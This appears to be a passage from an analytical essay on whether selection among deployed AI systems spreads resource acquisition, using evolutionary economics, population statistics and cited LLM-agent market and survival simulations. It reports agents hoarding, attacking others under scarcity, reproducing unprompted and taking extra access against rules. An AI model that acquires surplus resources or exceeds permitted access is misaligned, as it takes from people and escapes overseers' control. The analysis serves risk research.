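An argument for AI risk may start from the premise that every capable system has reason to acquire resources, and then add that acquirers will outcompete the others. If every system does acquire, there are no others. Selection needs variation, and it does less work the less variation there is. With a share $p$ of acquirers, whose fitness is $w$ times that of light users, one round of selection with faithful copying raises the share by

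$$\frac{p(1-p)(w-1)}{1+p(w-1)}.$$

At $w = 1.1$, this comes to 2.4 percentage points when half the systems acquire resources, 0.09 points when 99% do, and zero when all do. So the more systems the argument about single agents covers, the less the selection argument can add.

Selection could still act on how much each system takes. For example, every assistant might keep some surplus servers, but some might keep ten and others a hundred. An argument that keeping more servers will become more common needs evidence that doing so increases fitness, and the premise that every system acquires something does not provide that evidence.

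### One pool of servers

Every system may also try to gain resources when the group as a whole has no more to gain. Suppose two agents share ten servers, and each can choose whether to file a claim for all of them. If only one files, it gets all ten. If both file, or neither does, each gets five. Each agent does better by filing whatever the other does, because it gets ten servers instead of five if the other doesn't file, and five instead of none if the other does. So both file, and each ends up with the same five servers it would have had if neither had filed.

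Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), give a general result about such contests in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. They define a player's POWER as the best expected reward it could get by changing its own strategy while the other players keep theirs, averaged over the goals it might have. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, their POWER values add up to at least that number. The sum equals that number exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is already making its best response to the others.

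The proof is that no player's POWER can be lower than the reward it expects, and the expected rewards add up to the constant, so total POWER can't be lower than the constant. In the server example, when neither agent files, each could get all ten servers by filing, so their POWER values add up to 20 although there are only ten servers. When both file, each has a POWER of five, for a total of ten. Stavrianos admits that it seems odd for total POWER to fall as the players get better, and explains that a player who improves leaves the others fewer mistakes to exploit. Adding up what each agent could gain if the others didn't change what they do may therefore count the same servers twice.

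The result covers games played once for a fixed total. Over several years, companies build more data centres, so the total can rise whether or not any agent tries to get more. It can also fall if the agents use up what they compete for. The total may also include what people hold, so AI systems could gain as a group at people's expense. In their conjecture about resources, Turner and colleagues expect other agents to lose out, but they add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. A forecast that AI systems will gain at people's expense therefore needs a separate argument.

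### A hundred systems or a hundred copies

Suppose that each of 100 independently trained systems has a 2/3 chance of being an acquirer. This probability is only an assumption, though it matches the fraction of goals that favour going right in the left-or-right example. The expected number of acquirers is then about 67, and the standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is $\sqrt{100 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}$, which is about 5.

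Now suppose a company trains one system and makes 100 copies that all behave alike. There is a 2/3 chance that all of them acquire resources; otherwise none do. The expected number is still 67, but the standard deviation is about 47, and the actual number cannot be 67.

| Separately trained models among 100 systems | Expected acquirers | Standard deviation | Chance that more than half acquire | Chance that at least 90 acquire |
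|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 5 | Over 99.9% | Under one in a million |
| 5, with 20 copies each | 67 | 21 | 79% | 13% |
| 1, with 100 copies | 67 | 47 | 67% | 67% |

If each of 100 independent systems will probably acquire resources, then most of them almost certainly will. But if the systems are copies of one model, most of them acquiring resources is no more likely than any one of them doing so. This difference matters most for extreme outcomes. If serious harm requires 90 of the systems to acquire resources at once, it is very unlikely when they are trained independently, but when they are copies it is as likely as a single system acquiring resources.

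If a single acquirer can cause the harm, copying has the opposite effect. If each system has a 1% chance of being an acquirer, instead of 2/3, the probability that 100 independent systems include at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. For 100 copies of one model, the probability is 1%.

Real copies do not behave exactly alike, because they get different tasks and see different messages. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by the rough estimate above, about 62% of the internal model's agents on the message board joined and the rest did not. If the behaviour of any two systems has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of acquirers among $n$ systems is

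$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation for 100 systems from about 5 to about 16. Diez-Roux warns that analysts who ignore such correlation within groups get incorrect standard errors. A tester who treated the 100 systems as independent might report a margin of plus or minus 9 percentage points when it should be about 31, because the 100 observations give about as much information as nine independent ones.

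### Starting odds and relative fitness

It is possible to use both arguments in one forecast. With faithful copying, each round multiplies the ratio of acquirers to light users by the acquirers' relative fitness $w$, so after $t$ rounds

$$\frac{x_A(t)}{x_L(t)} = \frac{x_A(0)}{x_L(0)} \times w^t,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_L$ are the shares of acquirers and light users. A power-seeking theorem can at most inform the starting odds, $x_A(0)/x_L(0)$. The selection argument has to supply $w$.

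If 2/3 of a varied population acquire resources at the start, the ratio of systems that do to systems that don't is 2 to 1. Ten rounds at a relative fitness of 1.1 multiply that ratio by about 2.59, which raises it to 5.2 to 1, or 84% of the population.

The starting odds matter less over longer periods. A population that began with one acquirer for every nine light users would need about 30 more rounds to reach the same 84%. Harris proves more generally that a trait takes over the population if its long-run growth factor exceeds that of the systems without it. A high starting share therefore only brings the takeover forward if $w$ stays above 1, or delays the decline if $w$ stays below 1.

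The usefulness of resources can bear on both the starting odds and $w$, but each needs its own evidence, and it is easy to count one reason twice. The claim that most systems will seek power rests on its usefulness for an agent's own goal. Whether the systems that seek it will spread depends on what is useful to whoever decides which systems to copy. An agent that rents extra servers to check its work a thousand times may serve its own goal very well and still lose its customers.

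Double counting can also come from the data. Suppose a survey of deployed systems finds that 84% are acquirers after ten rounds of copying. An analyst who applies the same ten rounds to that figure gets 93%, which would be a forecast for ten rounds from now but is wrong as an estimate for today. Similarly, lowering both the starting odds and $w$ to allow for the same release test counts that test twice.

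### People who discard acquirers

In a breeder scenario, people control which systems get copied and can push acquirers' relative fitness, $w$, below 1. At $w = 0.8$, odds of 2 to 1 in favour of acquirers fall to about 0.21 to 1 after ten rounds, or a share of 18%. Acquirers lose their majority in the fourth round and drop below 1% in the twenty-fourth. This decline doesn't affect the power-seeking theorem, and most possible goals may still favour acquiring.

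How strict would people have to be? Suppose acquirers would have a relative fitness of 1.1 if nobody intervened, and that before each round of copying reviewers retire a fraction $d$ of the acquirers and a fraction $e$ of the light users. Then

$$w = 1.1 \times \frac{1-d}{1-e}.$$

If the reviewers never retire a light user by mistake, they need to retire just over 27% of the acquirers per round to bring $w$ down to 0.8, and just over 9% to keep the acquirers' share from rising. If they also retire 10% of the light users, they need to retire more than 18% of the acquirers to keep that share from rising. Reviewers who cannot distinguish the two types have no effect on the expected share, however many systems they retire.

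All this assumes that the population includes some light users to keep. If every system is a copy of one acquirer, retiring 27% of them leaves only acquirers. The 18% figure therefore does not apply to the company that copied a single model 100 times. After ten rounds of review, there is still a 2/3 chance that all its systems acquire, unless it retrains the model or brings in another. With five models, there is a 13% chance that all five acquire, which again leaves reviewers with no light users to keep. Buyers who want to be able to discard acquirers therefore have a reason to keep some variety among their suppliers.

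The forecasts of 84% and 18% depend on three further assumptions.

- The starting odds describe the systems in use. A count of goals gives these odds only if the measure over goals matches deployment.
- Relative fitness stays constant. If reviewers keep it at 0.8 for five rounds and then lose interest, so that it returns to 1.1 for the next five, the share after ten rounds is 51%. It could also drift upwards without any lapse, as acquirers that are hard to detect replace the ones that reviewers catch.
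- Copies keep the trait. If 5% of the acquirers' copies turn into light users, ten rounds at 1.1 take the share from 67% down to 57%, where faithful copying would have given 84%. Harris calls a trait heritable only if every successor of a program that has it has it too.

### Premises of a valid upward step

The argument needs different premises depending on whether the prediction is about how many systems will acquire resources, how much they will gain, or how their share will change. A missing premise is fairly easy to recognise in each case.

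| Premise | Sign that an argument has left it out |
|---|---|
| The collection that the argument counts has the same mix of goals as the systems in use | "Most goals" turns into "most systems", and nobody mentions what developers train or release |
| What one system gains by acquiring, it would still gain if the others did the same | The evidence comes from one agent acting alone, and the conclusion is about what all of them will gain |
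| The systems differ, if selection is to change their shares | The argument holds both that every capable system acquires and that acquirers will displace the rest |
| The forecast allows for how closely the systems' behaviour is correlated | It gives an expected number with no range, or treats copies as independent trials |
| Fitness and copying have evidence of their own | "Power is useful" is the only reason for both the starting share and its growth |

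Moving from a claim about single systems to a claim about a population can be sound without either of the two arguments. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and each handles 50 tasks a day. The company has tested the model on a random sample of those tasks, under its real budget and with the other copies running, and found that it takes surplus compute in 3% of them. The company can then expect the copies to take surplus compute in about 1,500 tasks a day in total. The number on a given day could be much higher, because one confusing instruction may reach all 1,000 copies at once.

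## Cases where a trait spreads although no system aims at it

Economists studied unplanned change in populations long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Textbook models assume that firms maximize profits and that buyers choose what they like best within their budgets. Critics have objected that real people know too little to do this. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Gary Becker in 1962 replied that a market can behave much as the textbooks predict even if nobody optimizes.

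### Lucky travellers and random shoppers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict that it will soon carry all the remaining traffic, although no traveller chose it for the petrol. If the stations move to another road, the travellers stranded on that road can drive on, so the traffic shifts there even though no traveller has switched roads.

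Alchian applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. If 50 firms employ ten workers per machine and 50 employ six, the average is eight. If 20 firms from the first group and five from the second close, the average falls to 7.6, although no surviving firm has dismissed anyone. Alchian says explicitly that his prediction concerns the characteristics of the set of firms and does not imply that any single firm changes.

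Becker's argument about buyers does not need selection. Cosma Shalizi's *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains it with a shopper who fills a basket at random on a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 60 a week and the share spent on onions is equally likely to be anything from nothing to all of it. The shopper buys 15 kilos a week on average when onions cost 2 a kilo, and 10 kilos when they cost 3. Average demand falls because the same money buys fewer onions. The shopper still has a one in three chance of buying more in a given week at the higher price than in a given week at the lower price. In a passage quoted by the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, Becker concluded that households behave "as if" they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, so falling demand is not evidence about how anyone decides.

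This argument applies only to limits that remove options. An essay on Econlib gives the example of a pedestrian who chooses at random between walking on and opening his wallet, so a mugger cannot deter him from walking on. Similarly, if AI agents picked their compute usage at random, a charge they did not know about would not lower their average use, but a hard cap would. The charge would have an effect only if someone removed the agents that ran up large bills, and the mechanism would then be Alchian's.

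Survival need not favour the firm that maximizes profit, which is the main objection to using these arguments to defend the textbooks. According to Econlib's biography of Alchian, he argued that surviving firms came close to maximizing profits, by luck or by design. In 1950 he made the weaker claim that a firm survives if its profits are positive, which only requires it to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. The market can also only select among actions that firms have tried. Alchian warned that economists may be "pushing" their luck if they argue that firms will converge on the best possible action.

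Firms that maximize expected profit can be less likely to survive than firms that don't. Suppose a cautious firm earns 10 every year, while a bold one has an 80% chance each year of earning 30 and a 20% chance of losing 50, which would close it. The bold firm has the higher expected profit in any year it operates, 14 against 10, but after ten years only about 11% of the bold firms are still in business, compared with all of the cautious ones. If firms neither expand nor copy one another, the cautious strategy makes up a growing share of the remaining firms despite its lower expected profit.

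Long survival is also weak evidence that a firm did anything well. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had stayed ahead purely by chance.

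### Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

When a type spreads because of selection, it is easy to credit the wrong trait. In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober distinguishes *selection for* a property, which occurs when having the property causes success in survival and reproduction, from *selection of* a kind of thing, which occurs when the process makes that kind more common. The blog post *does teleology hang on in venice* quotes his slogan that "'selection of' does not imply 'selection for'".

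Sober illustrates this with a toy that holds balls of different sizes and colours. According to *From Toys to Games*, its platforms have holes that get narrower towards the base. Shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection of green balls, but selection for small size. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in Sober's reply to him, explains this judgement by what would have happened if the colours had been different. In his version the holes are round, and a round marble of any colour would have gone through.

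In the earlier example, customers cared only about speed, and half of the acquirers happened to be fast. There was selection for speed, which resulted in selection of acquirers. A developer could check this by offering customers slow acquirers and fast systems that use few resources. If customers keep the fast systems, they were not paying for acquisition.

"Selection for acquiring" means that acquiring leads to more successors, which can be true of systems that have no goals. The selfish traits Hendrycks describes could therefore spread because they lead to more successors or because they accompany something that does.

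Selection pressure on one trait will keep changing another if the same mechanism produces both, but if the two occur together by coincidence, as with the green balls, the next designs may have one without the other.

### Twenty agents in two markets

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested two traits that share a mechanism. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a task. In each round, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents had no calculator, only a tool for submitting the answer.

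Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". They gave the new prompt to a new agent with a fresh balance.

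The agents were not told the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory and received no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rule either. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
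|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The populations changed so quickly because of the payment rules. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even if it is right 80% of the time, and one in the token market breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average agent in the first round fell far short of both. At that rate, it would have lost a little over 200 units per round and gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

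By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was earning about 70 per round, while the average in the token market was still losing about 60. As in Alchian's race, an agent could leave successors just by losing money more slowly than the others, even if it was not good at saving tokens.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market did not penalize it. Across the 1,751 agents in the study, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was similar in each condition, including the neutral one (0.78), so selection did not create it. It arises because the model, without a calculator, is more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps. In Sober's terms, the token market selected for brevity, and this led to selection of inaccurate agents. An accurate agent that used few tokens would have done just as well as an inaccurate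 one that used the same number. Giving all the agents a calculator might have removed the correlation.

The agents' behavior came from their prompts. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations". An agent told to be silent arguably does aim to be brief, but no agent aimed to save money or to get the answer wrong. Each agent's prompt stayed the same while the mix of prompts in the population changed, so this is a population-level finding.

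### Separating selection from biased copying

Some of the change in these populations could come from biased copying, which the second term of the Price equation measures, rather than from selection. For instance, a model that rewrites prompts may tend to make them longer and more careful, and accuracy would then rise even if nobody favoured accurate agents.

The neutral condition measures how rewriting alone changes the agents' traits. In each round the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Since an agent's traits had no effect on its chance of being removed or copied, the expected selection term was zero, and any change came from the rewriting or from chance. Repeating the run helps to tell these apart, because a bias in the rewriting pushes every run in the same direction, while the effect of chance varies from run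 to run.

Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%. In a single test, a rise this consistent would be fairly unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.039). But Pilgrim and colleagues ran 12 tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. After they correct for this, the p-value is 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they do not count the rise as an established effect, though they cannot rule out a bias.

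If the neutral rise does reflect a bias in rewriting, the estimated effect of selection depends on the baseline. Measured from the first round to the last, the effect would be a rise of 57 percentage points in the accuracy market and a fall of 27 in the token market. Measured against the neutral runs, it would be a rise of 27 points and a fall of 57, and selection in the token market would have had to overcome rewriting that pushed the other way. The 27 points for the accuracy market are probably too low, because only 0.74 agents per round were replaced there, compared with about two in the other conditions, so rewriting had fewer chances to act.

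The neutral runs also show how far one family can spread by luck. Each founding agent began with 5% of the population and no advantage, but by the last round the descendants of the most successful founder made up 32% of the agents on average. The figure was 93% in the token market. Someone who finds that a third of the agents on a platform descend from one design therefore needs a neutral comparison before looking for an advantage in that design.

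Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, whose results have more possible explanations. Agents decided how much of a resource to donate to one another, and recipients received twice the amount donated. After each generation the best-scoring half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those based on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes told the agents in the prompt to maximize their final holdings and said that the best-scoring half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection. The experiment also had no neutral condition, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that biased copying could have caused some of the changes.

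### What the token market shows about resource acquisition

Processing tokens takes computing power, so an agent's token use measures how much of this resource it consumes. Where tokens had a price, selection roughly halved consumption. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents had a general tendency to acquire resources.

Token use rose from 312 to 443 per answer in the accuracy market. But it also rose to 383 in the neutral runs, and the difference between 443 and 383 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The study therefore cannot attribute the rise to selection, although ten runs per condition are too few to rule out an effect.

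Even a clear effect would not have been resource acquisition, since an agent may need 443 tokens to write out two long multiplications. The agents also had no way to store tokens, gain access to anything or spend their balance. The experiment does show that an undesirable trait can spread quickly without any agent aiming at it. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the useless answers, which used few tokens, to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, and note that no agent was pursuing its own interest.

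The result might change under other prices. Suppose a market charged for both tokens and errors, and included agents like those at the end of the accuracy market (443 tokens, 6% errors) and agents like those at the end of the token market (160 tokens, 90% errors). The more accurate agents would lose less money only if the fine for an error were more than about 337 times the price of a token. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market with both prices as a follow-up, and they expect inaccurate agents to do worse wherever customers check the answers. Their study used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings in a pilot.

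### Users who copy successful users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated selection through imitation by users. Each of 512 simulated users has an assistant built on one of three models, with an instruction to be either Collective or Selfish. The models had written strategies under each instruction and turned them into code, and this code plays the games. After four games in groups of 4 or 64, each user looks at a random other user and may copy that user's model and instruction. The probability of copying is

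$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the other user did, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user copies someone who did equally well half the time, and someone who did better by 0.1 about 52.5% of the time. Small advantages can add up, because each simulation runs for 2,000 generations.

One of the three games is fairly close to resource acquisition. Players draw on a shared stock, such as a forest, and each can take a modest amount or twice as much. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes the modest amount, but one round in which everyone takes double destroys it. Selfish users ended up as 81% of the population in groups of 64 and 44% in groups of 4. Across all three games, the Collective share was 9% to 19% in the large groups and 18% to 56% in the small ones.

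If payoffs made no difference, each instruction would average a 50% share over many runs, because random changes turn Collective users into Selfish ones as often as the reverse. The shares in the large groups are far from 50%, which suggests selection. The 56% share in the small groups is only slightly above it.

These are shares of users' instructions, which are an imperfect guide to behaviour. Willis and colleagues tested the strategies for the shared stock against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds. Gemini's Collective strategies took the modest amount 33% of the time, and Claude's Selfish strategies did so 28% of the time. An increase in Selfish users could therefore change the amount taken from the stock a lot or very little, depending on which models they choose.

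The assistants in this study pursue selfish ends because their users tell them to, but nobody aims to increase the Selfish share. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to where imitation tends to lead, rather than a forecast, and they leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. The exact shares depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs, but larger groups carry a greater risk of poor outcomes across the settings they tried.

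Copying what succeeds can also spread cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) added mechanisms such as contracts between players, then simulated societies of language models in which models with higher payoffs became more common. The resulting outcomes were cooperative 90% to 100% of the time. In one game with contracts, the model Qwen-30B had the second-best score when all models were equally common but the second-worst after the mix of models had changed, so a forecast based on its initial fitness would have been wrong.

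### Behaviour that comes with the model

A population of agents can also gather resources without any selection, if the model they all run on already behaves that way. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they could gather food, trade and attack one another. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn and died when it ran out. The prompts gave no advice on strategy. Pasichnyk attributes the behaviour that emerged, including "resource hoarding", to what the model had learned before the experiment.

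Selection between policies could not have caused the hoarding, because every agent ran on the same model and no strategies passed from one game to the next. Deaths changed which agents remained, and so the mix of strength and speed, but not the model that made the decisions. The result is therefore individual-level evidence of how one model responds to scarcity. The evidence is weak because most settings were run only once, and Pasichnyk counted trades, attacks and survivors but did not measure hoarding. A measure of hoarding would have to compare an agent's stock with its needs. For example, 60 units of food last 30 turns if the agent uses two units per turn, but only 12 turns if it uses five.

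*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a similar simulated world, in which some larger models attacked other agents in over 80% of cases under extreme scarcity, without any instruction to survive. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. The paper presents this as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives", but a model trained on human writing may just be continuing a story about creatures with food and offspring in a familiar way. Growth in numbers also counts as selection only if some heritable types grow faster than others.

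Selection can also make a trait more common under conditions that make a fixed model show it less. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) examined the effect of raising all the payoffs in a game of cooperation and defection. In a simulated population whose members imitated successful rules, higher stakes strengthened selection until the rule "always defect" had taken over almost completely. Among language-model agents that played without any copying, the share of play that fitted this rule fell as stakes rose. Someone who tested only the fixed agents would therefore wrongly expect higher stakes to reduce defection in a market that keeps replacing its agents with copies of the winners.

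Pasichnyk proposes letting successful strategies pass from one game to the next, which would add selection to the survival experiment. Testing whether selection makes hoarding more common would also require neutral runs, in which randomly chosen agents pass on their strategies. If stocks grew equally in both kinds of run, the cause would be the model or the way it rewrites strategies, and choosing different agents to copy would not reduce the hoarding.

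## Cases where acquiring pays one system but not its type or its population

In most of the examples so far, whatever helped an acquirer also helped its type to spread. But acquirers can become rarer overall even when each does better than the light users around it. They can also take over a population and each end up with less than a light user had before. The three cases below use invented numbers, but each relies on a mechanism that biologists or economists have studied.

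### Gaining in both companies and losing overall

Two companies each run 100 AI agents, and one has many more agents that acquire surplus compute. Managers at both companies copy the agents that finish the most jobs, and agents that acquire surplus compute end up with 10% more copies than agents that use little. But surplus compute costs money, so the company with more agents that acquire it can hardly afford to expand, while the other doubles its fleet.

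| | Acquirers | Light users | Acquirers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 80 → 88 | 20 → 20 | 80% → 81.5% |
| Company 2 | 20 → 44 | 80 → 160 | 20% → 21.6% |
| Both | 100 → 132 | 100 → 180 | 50% → 42.3% |

The acquirers' share rises in both companies but falls in the whole population, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. This happens because the second company, where most agents are light users, grows from half of the population to almost two thirds.

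Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, write the change as a version of the Price equation for groups that start at equal sizes:

$$\langle w\rangle\,\Delta p = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i,p_i) + \langle w_i\,\Delta p_i\rangle.$$

$w_i$ is the growth factor of group $i$, $p_i$ is the share of the type in that group, $\Delta p$ is the change in its overall share, and the angle brackets mean an average over groups. In the example, the companies grow by factors of 1.08 and 2.04, which average 1.56. The covariance is negative, at −0.144, because the company with more acquirers grows more slowly. The last term, which measures the acquirers' gains inside the companies, is only +0.024. The sum is −0.12, and dividing it by 1.56 gives the fall of 7.7 percentage points.

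The reversal occurs only if the second company's fleet grows more than about 11% faster than the first company's. With a smaller difference, acquirers would gain overall as well. The companies must also differ in their mix of agents. If both started with 50 acquirers and 50 light users, the acquirers' share would rise to 52.4% in each company, and therefore in the population, however fast either company grew.

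If nobody moves agents between the companies, the decline does not last. With the same growth factors in every round, the overall share of acquirers falls to 36% after two rounds and 31% after four, and reaches its lowest point after five. By then the second company has 96% of all agents, so differences between the companies hardly matter, and acquirers' share is still growing inside it. Their overall share passes 50% again in the fifteenth round and then approaches 100%.

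### Bacteria that protect their rivals

The decline can continue if new groups with different mixes keep forming. Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used this idea in *Unto Others* (1998) to explain how unselfish behaviour can evolve. Selfish members outreproduce altruists inside each group, but groups with many altruists contribute more members to the next generation. Biologists call this group selection, though many prefer to describe the same cases as kin selection, in which altruists mostly help their relatives.

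Chuang and colleagues created such a case in a laboratory with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Producers made a molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic. The molecule passes through cell membranes, so non-producers in the same culture also became resistant, without the burden of making it. The non-producers correspond to the acquirers, except that they benefit from what others make and don't accumulate anything.

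In every mixed culture, non-producers grew faster than producers. But cultures that started with more producers grew larger (correlation 0.988). When Chuang and colleagues pooled ten mixed cultures with different starting proportions, the overall share of producers rose by about 10.5 percentage points on average.

They then let chance create the differences between groups. They diluted a population with 10% producers so much that an average of two or three cells founded each of 288 cultures. They grew the cultures in the antibiotic, pooled them, diluted the mixture and started again. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population.

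The effect depends on small founding groups because their starting shares of producers vary more. If the population is half producers and exactly two cells found each group, the standard deviation of those shares is 35 percentage points. With 200 founders it is 3.5 points, and hardly any group has enough extra producers to outgrow the rest. Chuang and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if the cultures grow to their maximum size, because the slower groups catch up.

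New companies that each start with a few AI agents from the general market would have the same effect as dilution. A single large provider that supplies every company with the same mix of agents would prevent that effect.

An optimality argument about the two companies is based on one agent's options. If leaving more copies best serves the agent's goal, acquiring is the better choice in both companies, so the argument predicts that capable agents with this goal will acquire. This remains true if acquirers slow their company's growth, as long as one extra acquirer among 100 agents slows it by less than the 10% that the agent gains. A selection argument that considers one company at a time predicts that the share of acquirers will rise, but one that includes the companies' growth predicts that it will fall, at least for five rounds.

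To tell these predictions apart, a researcher has to record the size of each fleet as well as the share of acquirers in it, and follow individual agents to see whether any switch. Even then, the second company might be growing because it has a better product, not because its agents are light users. Chuang and colleagues could rule out such explanations because they set the starting proportions themselves. A company could do the same by assigning different mixes of agents to otherwise similar branches.

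### Doubling or losing more than half

Acquiring resources can also be a gamble. Suppose a bold type of agent borrows money each quarter to rent extra servers. Its holdings double in a good quarter and fall to 0.4 times their value in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. A cautious type stays within its budget, and its holdings grow by a factor of 1.05 each quarter. Each type spends its holdings on copies of itself, so its numbers grow and shrink with them.

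The bold choice has the higher expected value, since the average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2. But if all bold agents have their good and bad quarters together, one good quarter and one bad quarter, in either order, multiply their numbers by $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, a growth factor of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, per quarter. The bold type shrinks in the long run while the cautious type grows.

| | After 10 quarters | After 100 quarters |
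|---|---|---|
| Bold type, expected size | 6.2 | 83 million |
| Bold type, median size | 0.33 | 0.000014 |
| Cautious type, size | 1.6 | 131 |
| Chance that the bold type is larger | 38% | 3% |

Both types start at a size of 1. The expected value of 83 million comes almost entirely from a few very unlikely histories with far more good quarters than bad ones.

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, give the general rule. If members of a type choose a risky action with probability $f$ and a safe one otherwise, and everyone faces the same conditions in each generation, the type's long-run growth rate is

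$$\mu(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(f x_a + (1-f) x_b\big)\big],$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the numbers of offspring from the risky and the safe action. The logarithm appears because populations grow by multiplication. In one of their examples, a parent that has 2 or 4 offspring with equal chance does worse in the long run than one that always has 3, because 2 × 4 is less than 3 × 3. For the same reason, Harris measures a line's long-run success by a geometric mean over generations. Brennan and Lo stress that their results do not depend on how individuals reach their choices, and that the individuals do not even need a nervous system.

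In the example, neither pure type has the highest growth rate. By Brennan and Lo's formula, the best type consists of agents that each randomize, taking the gamble about 26% of the time, and it grows by a factor of about 1.07. A population with 26% bold agents and 74% cautious ones grows just as fast in the next quarter. Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that, in a similar model, the growth of the whole depends only on average behaviour. But the bold agents then dwindle as selection removes them, even though the population would grow faster if it kept a few.

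The result also depends on how attractive the safe option is. With the same gamble, always playing safe is best if the safe factor is 1.2 or more, always gambling is best if it is two thirds or less, and a mixture is best in between. If only the two pure types compete, the bold type wins when the safe factor is below 0.89.

### Shocks that hit every copy

The example so far assumes that all bold agents have good and bad quarters together. Suppose instead that each agent's luck is independent. In a quarter, about 500 of 1,000 bold agents then double to 1,000 and the other 500 fall by 60% to 200, making about 1,200 in total. Because gains offset losses within each quarter, the bold type grows by about 20% a quarter and outgrows the cautious type. Selection then favours the choice with the highest expected value. This holds only if the type keeps reinvesting its gains in many new copies. A single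 agent that repeats the gamble with its own account still shrinks by about 11% a quarter in the long run.

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* describes individuals with independent risks as each living in a niche of their own. The risks to AI agents that serve unrelated customers would be fairly close to independent. Copies of one model would share risks if they depended on the same cloud provider or if reviewers might remove them all at once.

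Many real cases would fall between these extremes. Suppose the same shock hits every agent in some quarters, and each agent's shock is independent in the rest. The bold type outgrows the cautious one if shared shocks occur in fewer than about 45% of quarters.

*Alignment by Socialization* applies Brennan and Lo's model to copies of an AI agent. Each copy either completes its task or follows a rule that conflicts with the task. In each generation, only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose completing the task means taking extra access, and the environment rewards this in 80% of generations. A line of copies that always takes the access lasts five generations on average, because it dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule. The line grows fastest if 80% of its copies take the access. If the rewarded action is the same for all copies only half of the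 time, the best share rises to 88%. If it is never shared, always taking the access is best.

The same line does very well in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, where taking the access every time gives the highest growth rate. Selection in testing can therefore favour a type that dies out soon after deployment. The size of this effect depends on the model's strong assumptions that any copy taking the wrong action leaves no offspring and that the population is infinitely large.

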